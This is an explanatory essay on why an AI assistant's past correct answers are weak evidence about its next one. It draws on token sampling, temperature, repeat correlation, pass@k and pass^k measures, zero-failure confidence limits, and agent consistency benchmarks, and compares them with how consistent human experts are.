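# Why a track record is a poor guide to trusting an AI assistant's next answer

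## What is a track record, and how does an AI answer differ from a person's?

People can rarely check everything others tell them, so they decide whom to believe partly by remembering who was right before. For example, a driver may return to the mechanic who found the fault last time. People easily extend this habit to AI assistants, which are systems that use language models to answer questions or carry out tasks for a user.

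Suppose an office worker wants to know the 2024 US federal income tax for a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000. She asks a colleague and then an AI assistant, and both correctly answer $2,792. A month later she has lost her note of the answer, so she asks both again.

The correct figure depends on a rule that is easy to miss. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires taxpayers with taxable income below $100,000 to look up their tax in its printed table, which gives $2,792. Anyone who calculates it from the tax brackets instead gets $2,789. The colleague presumably knew about the table, and people who know such a rule in March nearly always still know it in April. This is less clear with the assistant. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) had four models calculate 51 invented tax returns, with four runs per model at each level of reasoning effort. On one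 run, Claude Opus 4 used the brackets and got the same $2,789. Scores also fell as the researchers required a model to get the same return right on more of its runs, so models must have got some returns right on one run and wrong on another. The models are long out of date, and their scores (the best got about a third of the returns right) are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The results still matter to the office worker because they show that one model can do the same job correctly and then incorrectly.

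An *informant* is any source, human or AI, whose word someone might take on a question. Its *track record* is the set of past successes and failures that an observer knows about, so one informant can have different track records with different people. For the office worker, the colleague and the assistant each have one success out of one. *Reliance* means acting on an answer, here by writing $2,792 on the form. It usually goes along with trust, but a person can say they distrust an assistant and still copy its number. *Feedback* is learning afterwards whether an answer was right, for example from an IRS letter. Hearing nothing doesn't quite count as feedback, because a three-dollar error may never come to light, and an observer who treats silence as success will give the informant a better track record than it has earned.

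### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes how the model produces each token. The model takes all the text so far, including the instructions, the question and any of the answer already written, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

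Their worked example is a customer-service system with four possible next steps: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, which gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and divides each result by their total, 19.125. Looking up the order is therefore the most likely step, with a probability of 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637, but the system would take a different step on more than a third of runs.

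*Temperature* is a setting that changes how far the favourite dominates. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a low value exaggerates the gaps between scores and a high value shrinks them. With the same four scores, Hydari and Iqbal get these probabilities:

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
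| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The ranking of the tokens is the same in every column. Lowering the temperature makes the model's output more consistent, but not necessarily correct. If a wrong token has the top score, the model will choose it more often at a low temperature.

Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so a token drawn early can affect everything after it. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) includes a figure showing ten answers by GPT-4, at temperature 1, to a puzzle about three unrelated girls. Olive has a sister, and Keira and Clarissa have brothers. Keira was the first child born in her family, and Clarissa and Olive were the last in theirs. Which girl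 has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa. Two of the ten replies open with the correct name, and the other eight open with Keira. Several of those eight go on to construct an argument that fits the wrong name, while two others contradict their own first sentence and conclude that the answer is Clarissa.

GPT-4 is several generations old. Newer assistants often write out their working at length, sometimes hidden from the user, before answering, which leaves room to recover from a bad start. But as Hydari and Iqbal point out, this working is itself a string of drawn tokens. If an assistant can also search the web or run code, one different token may lead to a different search query and so to different facts.

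A *sample* is one answer drawn in this way from the many the model could have given to the same question. A chat window normally shows a single sample, and Swoopes and colleagues suspect that this leads users to assume there is only one answer and that the system is confident in it. This remains a conjecture, because when 19 people each looked at a single reply and, in separate rounds, at ten replies at once in their experiment, the questionnaire responses showed no statistically significant difference.

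### Why the answer can vary even at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the decoder stops choosing tokens at random and always takes the one with the highest score, a method known as greedy decoding. The same question should then get the same answer every time, but on a shared commercial service it often doesn't, because of how computers add numbers.

Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token.

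The order of addition depends in turn on who else is using the service, because a server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the order in which the fast arithmetic routines add numbers depends on the shape of the job. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies server load as the main cause of the variation, since changes in load change the batch size and therefore the last digits of the scores. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can swap them. In an illustration from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the top word changes from "eggs" to "butter", after which the rest of the text can also differ.

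How much this matters depends on the model and the task. The largest effect in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) came from a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition. Across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, all with greedy decoding, its accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9%. More precise arithmetic brought the variation close to zero, so the problem can be fixed in principle, but the model then runs slower and uses more memory. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the random draw itself comes from a deterministic number generator. Somebody who controlled the starting value, the model and the hardware could replay an answer exactly, but an ordinary user controls none of these.

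Temperature zero is also going out of use. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, still let developers set temperature to 0.0, but warned that even then the results would not be fully deterministic. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advised developers to leave temperature at 1.0 because lower values could cause looping or worse reasoning. Google's models have since begun to ignore the setting, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to leave temperature out of requests to GPT-6 Astra.

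The office worker may be using a different model next month. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list four launches in the seven weeks up to November 9: Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. With human informants, the closest equivalent would be a colleague leaving and someone else answering under the same name.

People rarely ask a question twice in identical words. The model computes its scores from the text it receives, so rewording a question changes the scores and the odds of a right answer. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording multiple-choice questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points, though it also corrected some wrong answers. According to *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a minor rephrasing can also change the number a model gives or reverse its comparison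 of two things. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 dilemmas and detected no reliable shift in the choices of four models. That is some reassurance about newer systems, although individual answers can change without changing the average over 262 items.

### Three ways of asking again

"Asking again" can mean repeating the question in a new chat, repeating it in the same chat, or moving on to a new question. What the user can infer about the next answer from a past success depends on which of these they do.

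If you ask the same model the same question in the same words in a new chat, its answer is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, provided that the assistant carries nothing over. Many assistants do carry over stored memories, or look up live data that has changed in the meantime. Where they don't, the second answer doesn't depend on the first. People can't repeat a question this independently because, as Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, they cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. The colleague remembers the question, and probably remembers having said $2,792.

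Repeating the question in the same chat is closer to asking the colleague, since the model computes its second answer from text that now includes the first. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) compared asking a model each question 30 times in fresh chats with asking it 30 times in a row in a single chat. Asked for a random digit, GPT-4o picked 7 about 70% of the time in fresh chats, but within one chat it picked each digit about 10% of the time. On easy factual questions, the model mostly gave the right answer either way. On hard ones, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi, the most common answer's share dropped from about 0.68 in fresh chats to 0.39 in a single chat. Vo and colleagues read these shifts as the model correcting its own bias. Repeating a question may also hint that the earlier answer was unsatisfactory, much as it does between people. On either reading, the 30 answers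 in one chat are not independent of each other.

The probabilities of an assistant's possible answers change with each question, so an assistant that is nearly always right about the tax table may usually get the rules for a tax credit wrong. Wang therefore splits the variation in a model's results into the part due to drawing different answers to the same question and the part due to some questions being harder than others. A user who has seen only one right answer to one question cannot tell the two apart.

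### Coins and pupils

Statisticians call repeated trials *independent* when the result of one does not affect the probabilities for the others. Tosses of a fair coin are the standard example. After a head, the chance of another head is still one half.

Suppose half the pupils in a class know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the other half would always answer Sydney. If a teacher asks a pupil at random, the chance of a right answer is one half, just as with the coin. But a pupil who says Canberra today will say Canberra tomorrow, so after one right answer the teacher can count on the same pupil to be right again. Trials like these are *correlated*, meaning that one result changes what an observer should expect of the others. If the teacher asked every pupil only once, the results would look just like a series of coin tosses, because the correlation shows only when the teacher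 asks the same pupil again.

An assistant is more like a bag of bent coins, one for each question, where heads means a right answer. One coin lands heads 99 times in 100, another 60 times, another almost never. Repeating a question in a new chat tosses the same coin again, and asking a new question takes another coin from the bag. A coin's tosses would be independent for someone who knew exactly how it was bent, but the user doesn't know, so a head is some evidence that the coin favors heads. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the coins differ. If they are all bent alike, a head gives no information about which sort of coin it came from. If every coin has either two heads or two tails, the bag is equivalent to the class of pupils. Real assistants fall somewhere between, though *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that five recent models gave consistent answers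 over ten runs to between 89.6% and 97.4% of prompts about computer security and privacy.

Users can make two mistakes here, and only evidence about actual users can show how common they are. One is to treat a chance success as lasting knowledge. The office worker would make this mistake if the assistant had used the table the first time only by chance, and she trusted next month's figure enough to copy it onto a form because of that success.

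The other mistake, called *correlation neglect*, is to treat answers that share errors as separate evidence. Suppose she opens five new chats and gets $2,789 in every one. No answer influenced any other, but all five came from the same model, and if it nearly always multiplies out the brackets, she has seen one error five times. A second assistant from another company might not expose the error either, since Wang notes that similar models tend to perform similarly on each question.

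## How much does one right answer tell you about the next?

How much one success tells you depends on how much the coins in the bag differ, and one number can express this. Each question *i* has its own chance pᵢ that a particular assistant will answer it correctly, and p is the average of these chances over the questions a user might ask. Asking the same question again can change the outcome without changing pᵢ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. Milletarì and Kundu point out that pᵢ describes a task and an agent together, because another agent may find the same task easier or harder.

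In one of their examples, an agent meets only two tasks. The hard one comes up three times in four, and the agent succeeds at it 20% of the time. The easy one comes up one time in four, with an 80% success rate. The agent's average chance of success is p = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

### Splitting the variation in two

Score each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and for scores of 0 and 1 it always comes to p(1 − p). In the example that is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. A standard result, the law of total variance, splits it like this:

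p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Var(pᵢ) is the variation between questions, which arises because some are harder than others. For the two tasks it is 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.35)² + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.35)² = 0.0675. The remaining term is the variation between repeats of the same question, which happens to be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both tasks. The two terms add up to 0.2275, as before.

The *repeat correlation*, written ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance that lies between questions. Here it is 0.0675 / 0.2275, or about 0.30. Equivalently, Var(pᵢ) = ρp(1 − p). If ρ is 0, the assistant has the same chance on every question, and only luck separates right answers from wrong ones. If ρ is 1, it always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, like the pupils asked about Canberra. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used this quantity, which they call the intraclass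 correlation, to judge whether a measurement is repeatable. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting it whenever an AI agent's accuracy is reported.

### After a success and after a failure

Suppose a user draws a question at random from the bag and asks it twice, in separate new chats. The chance that both answers are right is the average of pᵢ². Since Var(pᵢ) equals the average of pᵢ² minus p², that chance is p² + ρp(1 − p). The first answer is right with probability p, so dividing by p gives the chance that the second answer is right too:

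chance of success after a success = p + ρ(1 − p)

The chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is the average of (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ, which is the variation between repeats, (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). The first answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, and dividing by that gives:

chance of success after a failure = p(1 − ρ)

For an assistant that answers 80% of questions correctly on average, the formulas give:

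| Repeat correlation | Before any answer | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| ρ = 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns differ by exactly ρ, whatever the accuracy. So ρ is how much higher the forecast for a question is after a known success on that question than after a known failure. When the assistant is usually right, a failure changes the forecast more than a success does. In the middle row, a success raises the forecast by only 0.1, because a success was already likely, while a failure cuts it in half.

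The formulas update the probability that the user has drawn a particular task. In the two-task example, a success raises the probability that the task was the easy one from 25% to 57%. The forecast chance of success on a second try rises from 35% to 54%, still not much better than a coin toss.

Someone who reasons "it was right once, so it will be right again" is assuming that the bottom row of the table applies. With ρ at 0.5, the assistant still has a one in ten chance of error after a success. With ρ at 0, the earlier success doesn't change the chance of error. A very accurate assistant will usually be right again whatever ρ is, but that is because its average is high, and a single success is weak evidence of a high average. Someone who concludes from one failure that an assistant can't answer a question is making the same assumption, but with ρ at 0.5 it would get that question right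 on the next try 40% of the time.

You can't tell from an agent's accuracy which row applies. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that are both right 73% of the time, the first with ρ = 0.66 and the second with ρ = 0.30. By the formulas above, the chance of a second success after one success is 91% for the first agent and 81% for the second. After a failure, the chances of success are 25% and 51%. A user who saw both agents fail would have good reason to retry the same question only with the second.

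A user's own record usually can't reveal ρ either. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can estimate ρ from one run per question. The teacher, likewise, could not tell the pupils from coins by asking each pupil once.

ρ also differs from *repeat consistency*, which is how often an informant gets the same result, right or wrong, when given the same question again. An assistant with a 98% chance of answering every question correctly would get the same result on two tries about 96% of the time, yet its ρ is 0 because no question is harder for it than any other. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency for each task as (2pᵢ − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The 98% assistant would score 0.92. Mustahsan and colleagues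 point out that a low ρ may mean that the agent is erratic, or only that the test questions are too alike in difficulty.

### One success in k tries, or k out of k

Researchers who run a model several times on the same task use two measures with similar names. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. This suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a version that works. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the measure to the paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k tries succeed, because a customer service agent has to handle the same request properly every time.

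For a question with success chance pᵢ, pass@k is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵢᵏ. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) reports the average of these values over its tasks. Both measures equal ordinary accuracy when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k only fall.

Researchers don't know pᵢ, so they estimate the measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model succeeds on three of four runs and k is 2. The four runs form six possible pairs. Three of those pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5. All six contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.56 for pass^2. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this method's estimates are too high on average because it can count the same successful run twice.

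The gap between pass@k and pass^k depends on ρ. Suppose an assistant has 90% average accuracy and k is 8. If ρ is 1, it succeeds on all eight tries for 90% of questions and fails all eight for the rest, so pass@8 and pass^8 are both 0.9. If every try has the same independent 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, while pass@8 is almost exactly 1.

For k = 2, ρ and the average accuracy determine pass^k, but for larger k the shape of the pᵢ distribution also matters. Wang found that a U-shaped curve, the beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, fits many models' question-level accuracies well. Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, so ρ = 0.5. With 90% average accuracy, it gives a pass^8 of 0.76. Another assistant with the same average and the same ρ might always answer 82% of questions correctly and have a 45% chance on each of the others, which would give a pass^8 of 0.82.

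Real agents fall between the extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 45 auditing tasks, such as tracing recorded sales back to invoices and bank statements, with eight runs per task. A run passed only if the finished spreadsheet met every applicable item on a checklist. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of its runs, and it passed all eight runs on 44% of the tasks. If every run had an independent 69% chance of passing, it would have passed all eight on about 5% of tasks. If ρ were 1, so that all eight runs on a task passed or failed together, it would have passed all eight on 69%.

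Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 66% of its runs, only three points fewer, but passed all eight runs on just 31% of tasks. A user who tried each model once on a few tasks would hardly notice a difference, though Claude Fable 5.1 is much less safe to rely on for a monthly job.

A model can have a high pass@k, meaning it is likely to succeed at least once in k tries, and still be very unreliable from one try to the next. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The small model Qwen3.8-27B had a single-try accuracy of 52%. It succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks and every time on 11%. Milletarì and Kundu compared it with a version that had received further training on such tasks. The trained version was clearly better on a single try, but over 20 tries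 the two had almost the same chance of succeeding at least once. The extra training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes.

### What a clean record proves

This applies even to a user who has never seen an assistant fail. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a success rate multiplies the observed success rate by the observed failure rate, so it gives an uncertainty of zero when there are no failures. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not establish that the true chance of success is 1.

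Surgeons face the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a simple rule for doctors who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. If something has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. For 50 cases, the upper limit is 6%.

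The rule comes from finding the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still be unsurprising. If an assistant fails at a rate f on independent new questions, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the exact limit, f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide to small medical trials. The table also gives the chance that an assistant with a 2% failure rate would answer the same number of questions without a mistake.

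| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% limit) | Chance that a 2% failure rate stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

After her first question, the office worker is in the top row, where one success rules out very little. An assistant that gets one question in fifty wrong would still answer 50 in a row correctly more than a third of the time. Ruling out a 2% failure rate at this level of confidence takes 149 successes in a row. This calculation is valid only if the user notices every failure. If half go unnoticed, the upper limit on the failure rate after 50 apparent successes doubles to nearly 12%.

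The 95% limit does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 5.8%, because that probability also depends on what the user knew beforehand. Suppose a user picks an assistant at random from a group in which some fail 10% of the time and the others fail 1% of the time. After 50 successes, the chance that the user has picked one of the worse assistants is less than 1% if the group is evenly divided, but 7% if nine in ten are of the worse kind.

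For this reason *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using all the available information about a risk, and warns that using a cautious upper limit in a later decision can backfire. A user deciding whether checking answers is worth the time might use 6% as the failure rate. But if every failure rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely at the start, the expected rate after 50 successes would be 1 in 52, or just under 2%, so the user would be planning for about three times as many errors as they should expect.

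### Why ten repeats are not ten questions

The limits in the table apply only to different questions that are drawn independently. If an assistant answers one question correctly fifty times, you learn a lot about how it handles that question but very little about how it handles any other.

Suppose a user wants to estimate an assistant's average accuracy, picks one question at random and asks it N times. Repeating the question averages away the luck of individual answers, so that part of the variance falls to (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/N. The other part, ρp(1 − p), stays the same size however often the user asks, because the question may have been unusually easy or hard. Comparing the total with the variance from asking separate questions once each gives the *effective sample size*, the number of separate questions that would be equally informative:

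effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten repeats at ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 questions. A thousand repeats would still be worth slightly less than two, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. Ten repeats would be worth ten questions if ρ were 0 and only one if ρ were 1.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) applied the formula to seven fairly small models that judged whether an answer agreed with a reference solution. On the part of the test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten judgments of the same item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking the model again did not remove the problem, because the correlation came from the items.

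Treating repeats as separate questions makes an estimate look far more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks and got an average success rate of 48%. Counting these as 400 separate tasks gives a 95% range of about 43% to 53% for accuracy on tasks of that kind. Accounting for there being only 20 tasks widens the range to about 34% to 63%.

It is therefore better to test an assistant on many different questions than to repeat a few many times. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs when variation between questions is five times as large as variation between repeats of the same question. Asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking ten questions 40 times each.

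Repeating a question does help predict later answers to that question, though. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating each model's 495 runs as separate problems typically made the margin of error about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For predicting performance on the same 99 problems, that margin was about twice as wide as necessary. Someone who will face the same question many times, and can check the answers, learns most about it by repeating it. The office worker's ten runs on her tax figure would all count toward predicting the eleventh, even if they counted for less than two separate questions in judging the assistant in general.

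### What a track record does support

A long record over varied questions supports an estimate of p, the average success rate on questions of that kind. The estimate applies to future questions only if they come from the same mix. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time on simple questions and 50% of the time on difficult ones. If nine in ten of a user's past questions were simple, the record will show a success rate of about 93%. If the user then saves the assistant for harder work, and half the questions are difficult, the rate drops to 74% even though the assistant has not changed. As Milletarì and Kundu note, more tries cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

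A model can be much better at one kind of work than at another that seems similar to the user. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of its tries at retail tasks, such as refunding part of an order, and on 50% at hotel and travel bookings. A shop owner who relied on a long and accurate record of the agent's retail work would have greatly overestimated how well it would handle bookings.

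The assistant also has to stay the same. Milletarì and Kundu define the chances of success for a fixed combination of model, surrounding software and tools. Zhou and colleagues add that their calculations would fail if a provider reused stored answers or changed how it ran the model during the test. Ordinary users usually can't tell when this happens, and old results then count towards an average that no longer describes the assistant.

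Even a good estimate of p is an average over many questions, but someone about to act on an answer needs pᵢ for that question. An assistant could be right on 95% of income tax questions and still get figures from the printed table wrong almost every time. The office worker's chance of getting $2,792 would then be close to zero, and she could not tell that from a long record of good tax answers.

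## How consistent are AI assistants, and are people any better?

How much the office worker should trust a second answer from her colleague or the assistant depends on how consistent each is. Researchers have tested this by running AI agents several times on the same tasks and by showing experts the same case twice.

### Giving agents the same task again

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and combining what it finds. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent handles simulated customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

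Each agent tried every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. A task's score is (2pᵢ − 1)², with pᵢ estimated as the share of successful runs. This gives 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if only three do. The agent's *outcome consistency* is its average score over all tasks.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists consistency scores from 0.58 to 0.84 on GAIA. GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study, succeeded on 62.8% of its runs, according to Princeton's *Agent* page, and its outcome consistency was only 0.60. A score that low means that on at least four in ten questions, it passed on some runs and failed on others.

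Agents were steadier on the airline tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. These figures fit three runs per task rather than five, which would mean GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks. By the same arithmetic, the older model in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* had mixed results on six, only one more, although its accuracy was 19 percentage points lower. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results site, reports a similar pattern on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable overall.

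The first version of the study used a faulty formula, which four readers reported. It gave a task a score of 0 whenever its runs disagreed, so the old scores are the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which dates from before the correction, gives a score of 0.538, meaning that all five runs agreed on 14 of the 26 tasks. On the other 12, the agent passed some runs and failed others. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* seems to use the old formula too, and its scores for 12 agents lie between 0.52 and 0.72. The GAIA scores deserve less weight because the team later found that agents could reach the correct answers in a stored file or on websites that host the test.

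Later models still vary, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the auditing tasks described earlier.

### What the scores imply about the next try

Outcome consistency can be converted into ρ. Since (2pᵢ − 1)² equals 1 − 4pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p), an agent's consistency over a very large number of runs would be:

C = 1 − 4(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)

A small number of runs makes an agent look steadier than it is. Five tosses of a fair coin give an average score of 0.2, although the coin's true consistency is 0. With K runs per task, the gap between the score and 1 is on average too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K. Princeton left this uncorrected on purpose, because the team wanted to describe the runs it had observed. Anyone who wants to estimate ρ from five runs should multiply the gap by 5/4 first. For three of the agents on GAIA, that gives:

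| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Estimated ρ | Chance of success after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 80% |
| Least accurate | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 61% |

Across all 15 agents, the estimates range from about 0.4 to 0.8, or from about 0.3 to 0.7 if the GAIA figures also come from three runs per task. In either case, no agent behaves like a coin with the same odds on every question or like the pupils asked about Canberra.

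The agents in the top and bottom rows have the same outcome consistency, but they are very different for someone who has just seen a correct answer. The least accurate agent is consistent mostly because it keeps failing. An agent that succeeds on 12.9% of its runs scores at least 0.55 on this measure, however erratic it is, while an agent that succeeds on half of its runs can score 0.

This matters for one of the study's more surprising findings, that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a large model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. That may be part of the explanation, but reliable failure must be too. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a small model from 2024 has an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76. Those figures fit three runs per task, with at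 least 16 of the 26 tasks failed on every run. Low accuracy doesn't account for all of the consistency, though. Another agent, with 25.7% accuracy on GAIA, had an outcome consistency of 0.82, far above the minimum for its accuracy, and its estimated ρ is about 0.7.

Better models could make these concerns about consistency irrelevant, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle but reply that agents are still far from always being right on realistic tasks. Their scores may understate how consistent agents are in everyday use, because researchers choose benchmark tasks that models can't yet do reliably. However, running agents at temperature zero may have made some look more consistent than they would be at ordinary settings.

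### Asking in other words

Rabanser and colleagues measured the effect of rewording by having GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, then dividing an agent's accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the originals. They capped the result at 1, so an agent that did worse on the rewordings scored lower, but one that did better got no extra credit.

On GAIA, only two of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the phrasing changed. GPT-5.5 kept 91%, and the least accurate agent kept 66%. Tool failures usually did less harm. When the researchers made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy.

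GPT-5.5 scored no worse on the airline tasks when they were reworded. The researchers say this is because a customer's request leads to only a few valid actions however it is worded, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a different web search, and the misunderstanding then grows. Rewording is therefore more of a concern for users in open-ended research than in routine requests. Even an unchanged overall score can hide different results on individual tasks, because tasks that go from right to wrong can cancel out tasks that go from wrong to right.

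### How much is luck and how much is difficulty?

Wang measured both kinds of variation across many benchmarks, calling variation between repeats of a question *prediction noise* and variation between questions *data noise*. The main finding is that prediction noise is usually larger. If that were true of a single model, ρ would usually be below one half.

But the finding concerns the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different language models, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of difficulty but leaves most of the luck. On MATH500, a set of math problems, the prediction noise in such differences was about twice the data noise.

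Wang's website also gives figures for single models on two sets of programming tasks. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the average model's score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and the part due to differences between tasks is 1.8. Variances are the squares of these numbers, so differences between tasks account for 1.8² / 2.2², or about two thirds, of the total variance. This share, ρ, is almost the same on the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro. For differences between two models, the corresponding shares are only about 1% and 3%. Applying the headline to a single assistant would therefore wrongly suggest that its successes on these tasks were nearly all luck.

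The published figures are rounded, so the true values of ρ could be anywhere from just under 0.6 to about 0.75, which is still close to the estimates for GAIA. Wang also found that more accurate models tend to have more questions that they nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong. If that trend continues, a single success will become better evidence that a model will get the same question right again, but no better evidence about other questions.

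### Experts who saw the same case twice

The office worker's colleague answers consistently because people either know the rule or don't. Even simple recall varies a little. In *To What Extent Is Memory Measured by a Single Recall?*, the psychologist Warner Brown (1923) asked students to list the US states twice, half an hour apart, and on the second attempt they recalled some they had missed on the first. Temporarily forgetting a state is different from naming a different capital of Australia each day, though. When someone knows a fact well, it seems safe to expect the same answer again. Assistants are also consistent on easy facts, as the repeated questions to GPT-4o showed.

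People are much less consistent when they have to make a judgement. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that they didn't. The changes were concentrated on certain pairs, and most were to "inconclusive". The examiners repeated none of the four wrong matches they had declared in the first round, but they repeated 30% of their wrong decisions that two prints did not match.

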